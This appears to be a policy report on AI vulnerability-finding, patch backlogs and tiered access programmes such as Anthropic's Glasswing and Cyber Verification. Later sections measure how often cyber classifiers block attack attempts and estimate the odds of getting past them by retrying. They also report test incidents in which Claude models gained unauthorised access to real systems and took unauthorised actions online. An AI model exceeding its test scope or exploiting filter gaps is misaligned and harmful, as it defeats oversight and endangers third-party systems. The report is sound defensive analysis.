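For many flaws, having a strong model gives no lead over rivals. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter for the news site CyberScoop, describes an experiment he ran. He had no coding experience and used only a MacBook and two free AI models.

Otto first asked Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 where a beginner should look. He wanted software that people relied on but that thousands of experts had not already examined. The model suggested plugins for WordPress, a system that runs many websites. He chose WPIDE, which lets administrators edit files and run code on the server, and which more than 40,000 sites use. He installed it, opened its folder and, following the AI's instructions, searched for particular pieces of code, often without knowing what they did.

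After six hours, he had found, tested and reported a cross-site request forgery flaw. An attacker exploits this kind of flaw by luring a logged-in administrator to a malicious web page, which makes the administrator's browser send a command to the site without their knowledge. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number. CyberScoop called it critical, although an attacker would need an administrator to open the malicious page.

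One success does not show how often beginners would succeed, and Otto might not have written the story if he had found nothing. But his method required little skill and no special access. As he points out, thousands of other people can do the same, and some of them mean harm. Flaws this easy to find are probably the ones people rediscover soonest, so they give the holder of an unrestricted model little lasting advantage. They also mean that a site's owner has to worry about many possible intruders, not only a powerful one.

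### When many people hold different flaws

If strong models spread within months but keep finding different flaws, no single holder will have power over everyone else for long, because many parties will each have their own ways to break into systems. Two rival states could both break into each other's ministries, which is dangerous but less one-sided than if only one could. A small hospital would gain nothing from that balance, since it could not hit back at either state and would face more potential intruders than before.

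Suppliers would have trouble solving this problem by searching more thoroughly. Suppose an attacker has ten separate ways into a program, and the supplier has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At the 16 per cent rate from Echo's test, the chance is practically zero.

Defenders have better odds where an attacker needs a chain of flaws, as in a modern browser, because patching any one of them breaks the chain. If an exploit uses three flaws and a defender's search has a 16 per cent chance of finding each, the exploit has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving the search. Low overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find therefore helps attackers most against software with few barriers, which small organisations often have.

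Low overlap also weakens the case for giving defenders a head start with a single model. Members of Glasswing could search their software with Mythos for months, patch everything it found and still be open to an attacker who used GLM-5.3. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, warns that a defender who relies on one model may never see the flaw that an attacker is about to exploit with another.

Using several models would help, and it need not cost much. In Echo's test, the three models together found 121 issues, about two and a half times as many as the average model found alone, for about $355 in total. Suppliers could also share what they find, so that only one of the companies using a common library would need to find a given flaw in it.

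Ablon and Bogart explain that a spy agency gives up little by reporting the flaws it has found if its rival holds the same ones, but that a small overlap might justify keeping them secret. If every agency reasons this way, each will leave its own country's hospitals exposed to any of its secret flaws that rivals have also found.

Some defences work even if attackers and defenders never find the same flaw. Anthropic suggests using models like Mythos to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent most mistakes in how a program handles memory. This can remove flaws that no model has found yet. It would not have helped the four hundred clinics, because the missing check in their program had nothing to do with memory.

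## How fast found flaws are fixed

A supplier that finds a flaw before an attacker does gains only time to fix it. Its customers stay exposed until somebody writes a patch and they install it, and AI has sped up both steps much less than it has sped up finding flaws.

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free software library that unpacks medical scans, and several hospital suppliers build it into their products. In May an AI model flags a mistake in the library. Nobody looks at it until July, because thousands of other findings are waiting. A reviewer then reproduces the crash in a day and sends the volunteers a report. They have full-time jobs and forty other reports to read, so their patch comes out in late August. One supplier puts the patched library into its October release. A hospital tests that release for a month, since a bad update could stop doctors from opening scans, and installs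 it in November.

Each delay is reasonable, but together they add up to six months. A little over four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an open-weight model nearly matched it at writing exploits. At that pace, anyone could download a model about that strong before the hospital had fixed the flaw. A head start for defenders protects only the machines that are patched before attackers catch up.

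### Where reports wait

In Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, AI finds possible flaws faster than people can check and report them. The model produces candidates, which are possible flaws that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms reproduce them, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls this human checking "the rate limiting step". By 2 November the firms had checked 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, about one in six. They had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs are still unreported for lack of capacity.

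Maintainers are the next bottleneck. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and at that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If nine reports in ten look urgent, a volunteer still has to read them all to find the worst.

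Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster, since they have paid staff and don't have to report the flaws to anyone else first. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

### What the Glasswing figures count

People have judged Project Glasswing by numbers as different as 129,000 and 217, partly because they were counting different things.

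The largest numbers come from the partners' searches of their own software. By 22 May, about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic announced at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The October figure covers every level of severity, so it can't be compared directly with the May figure. Anthropic's open-source scans had added another 5,500 verified flaws by October. Of all these verified flaws, a little over 33,000 had been rated high or critical so far.

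The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that estimate would be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer. None of these figures measures how many flaws the partners fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products never appears in Anthropic's public records.

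Those records cover only the open-source scans. They consist of the dashboard, which gives totals, and a ledger that lists each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers (dashboard) | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patches released (dashboard) | 97 | 421 | 629 |
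| Entries in the ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked fixed (ledger) | 27 | 202 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 7,349 entries in the November ledger. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 were with maintainers, and 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The other 2,073 were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

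Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives a fix rate of 0.6 per cent, but most of them are guesses that no human has checked and no maintainer has heard about. Dividing the 629 released patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12 per cent, which is still low but is a better measure of how maintainers are coping with the reports they have received.

The two counts of fixes also differ for the autumn. VulnCheck stressed that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the number of released patches on the dashboard rose by 208. Garrity had already noticed a mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. The ledger may also lag because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk.

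In Garrity's September count, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. This supports VulnCheck's worry that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held back its reports. VulnCheck also cited a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, but it seems to have misread the figure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own.

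### How a backlog grows

If a project starts with no unfixed flaws, a simple formula gives its backlog:

unfixed flaws = (found per month − fixed per month) × months

Suppose a hospital supplier starts using a strong model that finds 100 real flaws a month, and the supplier's programmers fix 40. After six months, it has (100 − 40) × 6 = 360 unfixed flaws. If the supplier hires enough people to fix 80 a month, the backlog still grows by 20 a month, and switching to a better model that finds 200 would make it grow faster. The backlog shrinks only when programmers fix more flaws than the model finds. If the model later finds only 20 a month because few are left to find, the original team could clear all 360 in a year and a half.

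Anthropic's reports to open-source projects can fill in the formula. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches, which left 1,499 reports open. Over the next 5.4 months, maintainers received about 648 reports a month and released about 99 patches a month:

(648 − 99) × 5.4 ≈ 2,960

About 4,460 reports were open in November, about three times the 1,499 open in May. At 99 patches a month, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if no more arrived.

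Four years is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are wrong and will never need a patch, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many reports were only weeks old in November. But there are also more findings that have not been reported yet. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates at its pace so far. By November the company had sent about 3,500 more reports, but its models had produced almost 15,000 more candidates.

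### Who holds the lists

Somebody who gets hold of a list of unfixed flaws doesn't need the model that found them. A good report gives the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, which is close to what ExploitGym gave the models it tested. Mythos Preview had a 5 per cent success rate in that test with the usual defences on. At that rate, 4,000 confirmed flaws would yield about 200 exploits. Attackers are known to have used only two of the published flaws credited to Anthropic, but a thief with the unpublished list could attack before any patch existed.

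Anthropic probably has the longest such list. In November it included up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that had not gone to maintainers and more than 31,000 unchecked candidates. The six security firms know about the flaws they have checked. Each Glasswing partner has a list for its own products, which may run in thousands of other organisations. Maintainers keep their own lists, sometimes in an inbox protected only by one volunteer's password, and joint repair efforts such as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse combine findings from many sources. Every holder has to keep its list secret, and a stolen list stays useful for longer when patching is slow.

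The ledger lets outsiders check part of what Anthropic knows. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but changing even one word of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten them. The ledger would not reveal an employee who used or sold a flaw before the report went out, and it has no entries for most of the candidates.

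Deadlines limit how long anyone can keep a flaw secret, if finders stick to them. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being published, though the policy allows extensions. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline leaves less time for somebody to steal or misuse the list. But if the volunteers who maintain the scan library can't write a patch in 30 days, publication would reveal the flaw to everyone before it is fixed.

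curl has given up secrecy for lesser flaws. Since 26 October, KIberblick reports, the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was receiving so many. Attackers can read them too, but the maintainers can save their private handling for the few flaws that could do serious damage.

### Patches written by AI

The backlog would be much less worrying if AI could write patches as fast as it finds flaws. People disagree about how close it is to doing so. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, sets out the evidence on both sides.

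The password-manager company 1Password tested how well AI could fix complex flaws, which required substantial changes in several parts of a program. Of the AI's patches, 26.0 per cent fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved. Another 53.9 per cent left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. 1Password concluded that a person checking such a patch often needs to understand the code well enough to have written a correct one.

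Trail of Bits, a security company, replied that the study was misleading. Some of the study's prompts told the AI to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings, not the highest. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the exploit that came with the flaw.

Blocking one exploit is a much easier standard to meet than fixing the flaw, as Trail of Bits itself acknowledged. In the clinic program from the first example, an AI might add the missing check to the page that displays test results but not to the one that downloads them as a file. The original exploit would fail, but a patient could still download everyone else's results.

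A third test, PatchBench, used a stricter standard. It took steps to stop the models from reciting fixes they had seen in training, and checked that each patch removed the whole flaw and left the program working. The AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best solved 59 per cent of the 213 tasks, and 67 were not solved by any system. PatchBench covers only C and C++ programs, but its results are probably the best guide of the three, because 1Password chose only hard repairs and Trail of Bits counted incomplete ones.

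A success rate of one half saves work only if checking patches is quick enough. If a share *p* of the patches are good, a maintainer has to check 1 ÷ *p* of them on average to find one that works, so AI saves time only if checking a patch takes less than *p* times as long as writing one. At PatchBench's one half, a maintainer who needs four hours to write a patch saves time if they can check one in under two. At 1Password's 26 per cent, they would have to check each one in about an hour. Checking is probably quick enough for a one-line repair, but for a complicated one, 1Password may well be right that the maintainer should write the patch themselves.

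### Help for maintainers

By October, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That month it launched OSS Scanner to try to shorten this first queue. The service is free for important open-source projects that sign up. It scans their code and sends the model's reports to the maintainers without human review.

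The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers now have to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The two volunteers with the scan library would be unwise to join. The curl project is much better organised, but most of the reports its maintainers checked from their batch of 45 described no vulnerability.

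KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and includes reproducible proof before a maintainer sees the report. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports each sends does not explain the difference in their fix rates. Careful checking may explain part of it. But KIberblick is describing its own work, and Anthropic scans some of the world's most important software, whose maintainers also get reports from many other people.

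Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund, given as credits for using Claude, for organisations that help secure open-source software. The fund will support work on patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and making programs resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

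Credits can pay for many draft patches, but they can't replace the income a volunteer would lose by cutting back on paid work to check those patches. Credits will help most with simple flaws, whose patches are quick to check, and with projects that already employ someone to check them. For the scan library, a part-time salary would probably help more.

### When more searching helps attackers

Finding more flaws can leave people less safe for a while, even if defenders search as hard as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model. A system contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so as long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

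usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones, because the defenders have probably found only one of those 10. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, none are left. More searching therefore favours attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and favours defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in invasions, where larger armies first help an attacker exploit gaps in the line and then help the defender close them.

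Echo's test of three models suggests that current searches are still in the range where better searching by both sides helps attackers. Each model found about 48 of an estimated 288 issues. If an attacker and a defender each ran one such search, the attacker could expect 48 × (288 − 48) ÷ 288 = 40 usable flaws. If each found 96 issues instead, the attacker could expect 64.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss ways reality might differ from the model. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, and in 2019 it seemed plausible that automated tools would lead both to the same ones. In Echo's test, though, the AI models agreed about as often as expected by chance. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programmers keep writing code.

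The Glasswing figures raise a further problem. In the model, a flaw is harmless as soon as a defender finds it. Suppose instead that only a share *f* of the flaws that defenders find have a patch installed before the attacker strikes. The formula becomes:

usable flaws = A × (1 − f × D ÷ N)

If both sides always find the same number of flaws, the attacker's total now peaks when each has found *N* ÷ 2*f*. When *f* is below one half, that is more flaws than exist, so the attacker's total keeps rising however much both sides improve at searching.

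In November, 12 per cent of Anthropic's reports on open-source projects had a released patch. If every user installed those patches at once, *f* would be 0.12. In that case, even if both sides found all 288 of Echo's estimated issues, the attacker could still use about 253 of them. In practice, users take longer to install patches. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

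The 12 per cent will rise if maintainers work through their backlog. Other software is already past the turning point. Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it found with Mythos Preview, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so *f* for those flaws was probably close to one within weeks. A hospital can therefore gain a good deal from AI searches of its browser but very little from searches of its scan library, even if the same model searches both.

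## How developers sort users, and who is left out

Patches can take months to reach the machines that need them, so defenders benefit from starting early. Differential access means giving defenders more or earlier use of a capability than the general public gets. Someone then has to decide who counts as a defender. The clinic company's programmer and the thief may type the same request, so the model's developer has to consider who is asking as well as what they ask for.

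### Three ways to favour defenders

Policy researchers developed the idea in 2025, when models were much weaker at hacking. They complained that developers asked what harm a capability could do but seldom asked which defenders could safely use it. In their scheme, a developer measures what the model can do, decides what it most wants to protect, and picks one of three approaches.

Under Promote Access, the developer opens low-risk abilities to everyone and may also pay or train defenders to use them. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its customers are and unlocks different abilities for different people. Under Deny by Default, the developer limits the most dangerous abilities to a select few or, in the most extreme form, to itself and governments.

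The right approach also depends on the defender. The researchers asked how securely an organisation could handle a powerful tool, and how badly other people would suffer if someone broke into the organisation's systems. A large cloud company scores high on both counts. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have one person looking after all its computers, so it badly needs help but would struggle to keep a login safe. Under one proposal, whoever runs the model would attack other organisations' systems at their request and tell them what it found, so those organisations would not need access to the model themselves.

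Anthropic's first programme was close to Deny by Default. Over the next six months the company moved a long way towards Manage Access.

### Glasswing from fifty members to two hundred

When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology or security companies, and the other two were JPMorganChase, a bank, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. None of the named partners was a hospital or power company.

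Developers had a good reason to start with the big suppliers. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer without having to use the model itself. But Microsoft will not search the billing program that only a few hospitals use, or notice that one of them left a server open to the internet.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that had few members before. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing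 cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm on that scale is a sensible basis for choosing 150 organisations from the whole world, but almost no single hospital would qualify. Members also had to meet security requirements before they could log in. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

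Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic admitted no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Fable 5 came out a week later with filters that blocked dual-use security work, so it was little help to defenders who needed to test an exploit.

In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. The scans run through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. Users of these products cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model. A list of flaws can still help an attacker, particularly if it covers a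 free library that thousands of other companies use, but the attacker would have to write the exploits without Mythos.

### From application to approval

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single scheme to replace Glasswing and an earlier Cyber Verification Program, which had relaxed the filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The new scheme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

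| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
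| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points before somebody else does. Suppose three people run a small company that does this for hospitals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the rules they face.

One of the applicants first enters the company's legal name, address and registration number, shows a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. The applicants then describe their work and what they want to use Claude for. If they asked only for Defense Access, they would also have to confirm that their logins require more than a password and that they replace their access keys at least every seven days.

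A three-person firm that writes exploits for a living needs Red Team Access, which requires evidence. An established testing firm can provide one recognised accreditation or a recent CVE entry that credits it with finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and produce a recent contract, test report or client reference. If only one of the three people has a certificate, the firm fails, however good they are. It could still qualify by finding a flaw in somebody's product and being credited in a CVE entry, which is arguably better evidence of skill than a certificate.

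They also have to confirm that they run background checks, work only on devices the company controls, and restrict what those devices can connect to. This approval covers only their own systems. They need a second approval to use the model on behalf of their hospital clients, who may see only the finished reports.

Some applicants may fail for reasons they cannot change. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and whether anyone could force the organisation to hand over its access. An honest hospital supplier could therefore be refused because of its government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

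Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation for Specialized Access, the top tier, and applicants have to show what they cannot do in the tier below. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without needing new approval for current models. An organisation that applied in October therefore had to argue for access that an equally important one, chosen by Anthropic in April, got more or less automatically.

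### Filters, records and withdrawal

Once Anthropic approves a user, it adjusts the cyber classifiers to the user's tier. The underlying models stay the same, but the classifiers block less. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference, and it leaves the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, unchanged.

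With fewer filters, the company relies more on monitoring users. It normally keeps members' data, and staff can review activity that automatic checks have flagged. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for weaker filters. The surveillance also creates a security risk. If the three testers find a flaw in a hospital's scanner, Anthropic's records may now contain a description of it, giving thieves another place to steal it from.

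Some organisations are exempt from data retention when they use the programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Both arrangements protect secrets, but they could make it harder for Anthropic to work out what happened if someone misuses the programme.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawal stops the user from making new exploits but not from using those they have already saved. A refused applicant may apply again after seven days, and Anthropic also decides that application.

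### What each tier lets through

The tiers differ sharply when someone tries to use them for an attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on simulated operations in which information is incomplete and later steps depend on earlier ones. Irregular built it because strong models were nearing full marks on older benchmarks of isolated tasks, and to learn how much a model could help an unskilled attacker.

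On this benchmark, the public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

Defense Access therefore helps a dishonest member much less than its name might suggest. The filters missed 8 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of getting past the filters at least once. They would also probably leave a record of about nine blocked attack attempts under a name that Anthropic had checked against a passport.

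At the Red Team level, the classifiers did not hinder this kind of attack, so safety there depends almost entirely on choosing the right people and noticing quickly when one of them does something wrong. That makes the limit of 75 users and the demands for evidence seem more reasonable.

The figures don't show how often each tier blocks legitimate work. A filter that stopped 46 out of 50 attacks would still be a bad tradeoff if it interrupted a hospital's security team every hour.

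### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI offered defenders broader access from the start through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, though to a weaker model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. That was reasonable under the 2025 scheme, which recommends looser access for less dangerous abilities.

OpenAI has since tightened access as its models have improved. In August it split its defence programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Only the higher tier got the stronger model, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Red covers simulated attacks and the tools for them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers in November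 and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

The two companies' tiers look similar but use different technology. Anthropic mostly changes the filter around a model that the public also uses. OpenAI trains separate Cyber models, which are better at security work and refuse less of it. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI also trained the newest of these models to stay within the scope that researchers set.

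Each design fails in a different way. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so anyone who tricks Fable's filter gets something close to Mythos. Someone who gets past the filter on OpenAI's public Astra still has only Astra, which is weaker than GPT-6 Cyber at most security tasks. But anyone who stole GPT-6 Cyber would have a model that its developer had already trained to refuse less.

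Google's Fairwind Program also gives vetted defenders the company's Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, Shao reports. Google had previously focused more on a cheap, light model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code.

Having three programmes helps honest applicants, because a firm that one company wrongly rejects can try another, but it also helps dishonest ones. If each company independently catches 90 per cent of malicious applicants, a malicious applicant who tries all three has a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting into at least one. The companies could lower that chance by telling one another whom they had refused, but then one company's mistake might keep an honest researcher out of all three.

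### Who waited, and for how long

Independent researchers waited about six months for a regular way to apply for Mythos. Since October they have been able to apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. Red Team Access is still only for organisations, so a researcher who works alone and writes exploits to prove that flaws are serious has to join or start a company to get it.

Much of the advantage that the delay was supposed to protect was gone before the delay ended. By the time a lone researcher could apply to use Mythos, an attacker could probably have used GLM-5.3, which was almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, without anyone's approval. Anthropic had newer models by then, so the researcher still got something better.

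Small testing firms were in much the same position until October, and some still are. The certificates and background checks that reassure Anthropic cost money, and a new firm has to wait to complete its first year of registration. Reviews for Red Team Access were also taking longer than the two-week target because so many organisations had applied.

Few hospitals and utilities were included in April, and some more were added from June. Since October, operators of critical infrastructure have been able to apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic thinks suits most of them. But the security rules will become stricter on 15 December 2026, when members must use logins that a fake website cannot capture, such as those based on a physical key. A large power company will manage this easily, but a small hospital that still has to replace its old computers may not, and would then go without help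 because its security was poor.

Access also does little for a hospital that has no staff free to use it. Anthropic (2026) addressed this problem in October when it launched its Cyber Mission, conceding that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. The mission includes a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which brings models, threat research and engineers to the organisations that need them. On-site engineers would probably help a small utility more than any change to a filter. The programme starts with government systems and the equipment behind power, water and transport, so hospitals will again have to wait.

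Open-source maintainers could apply separately from the beginning through a scheme called Claude for Open Source, but some important ones were left out at first, including curl's Daniel Stenberg. Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, or sign up for free scans without having their own login.

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, thinks the same problem has returned with OpenAI's newest model. Companies such as Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can use it, while the independent maintainers whose code they depend on face automated searches. That is a fair description of the launch, though OpenAI is also extending early tests of Astra to more individual researchers, and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

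Maintainers already get more reports than they can handle, so a strong model may be more useful to them for checking those reports than for finding more flaws. A maintainer who can reproduce an exploit in ten minutes does not have to spend an evening working out whether it is real. Defense Access allows that kind of confirmation, so it suits maintainers better than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

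Many defenders outside the United States remain at a disadvantage. The June expansion reached more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. People elsewhere benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes a product they also use, but Glasswing's members had little reason to look for flaws in the software that runs one small country's tax office.

### When filters stop the wrong people

Filters do the most harm to defenders when there is no time to contest a refusal. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) warns that increasingly restrictive models are hindering people who respond to attacks as they happen, while the attackers work without such limits.

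A hospital's security officer might find an unfamiliar program copying patient files one night. She pastes it into a public model and asks what it does and how it spreads. The classifier blocks the request because it contains malware and resembles a question about how to spread it. She could apply for Defense Access, but a decision can take up to two days, too late to help her that night. It would be sensible for the hospital to apply in advance, but overworked hospitals tend not to.

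Anthropic tells even approved members to expect some refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows. Bianco wants security teams to have more control over the AI they depend on. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would give its team that control, and Anil Madhavapeddy turned to an open-weight model when Claude Fable refused his request. But if defenders have to use a weaker model because the stronger one refuses, differential access puts them at a disadvantage when it was meant to give them a head start.

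For some companies, the public models would be almost useless. Escape, which joined Anthropic's programme, says that building offensive security tools is its whole platform. Its customers want to know how an attacker would get in, and a filter on offensive work would block most of what it sells them.

Checking applicants leads to similar mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are criminals. A check that catches 95 per cent of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of everyone else would admit one criminal and turn away 499 honest applicants. The company could demand more evidence to keep out the last criminal, but it would probably refuse many more honest people, mostly those from small firms with short track records.

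### When approved access goes wrong

Checking a passport confirms a user's identity but can't predict what they will do next year. A tester who passes every check in October could be in debt by March, and could attack another target with an exploit saved from an authorised job. Records might show that the model wrote the exploit, but they would not show where the tester later used it, since the second attack would not need the model.

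If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled its 25 places in the top tier, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. Anthropic can review 200 organisations in depth, but it has to rely largely on them to vet their own staff.

Trustworthy people can also lose control of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

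These incidents did not require anyone to be malicious, so identity checks would not have prevented them. The safeguards that matter here are ordinary ones around the model, such as a test network that is actually closed. Requiring Red Team members to restrict their machines' outgoing connections may be more useful than it seems, because it limits the damage from a careless setup as well as from a thief.

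People can also gain access without passing any check. There were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos in April 2026, the month Glasswing began, even though only about fifty organisations were supposed to have the model at that point.

Several of the later rules would make this kind of intrusion harder or shorter. A login tied to a physical key is hard to steal remotely, and a thief who copies a seven-day access key can use it only until it expires. These rules also create much of the paperwork that keeps small defenders out. Anthropic could ease that conflict by paying for the keys and setup, which would cost very little compared with the $100 million of free use it promised Glasswing's first members.

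## Government control of access, in the United States and abroad

For two weeks in June 2026, no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Until that spring, developers alone had decided who counted as a defender. American officials now share that decision, although Congress has passed no law giving them this role. They have relied on requests, an executive order, and export rules written mainly for goods and technical secrets.

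| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April (reported) | Objects to about 70 new Glasswing members | None |
| 2 June | Sets up voluntary early testing of models | Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control letter to Anthropic |
| 26 June | Lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 | Second letter, with a list of exempt organisations |
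| 26 June | Gets OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | None, only a request |
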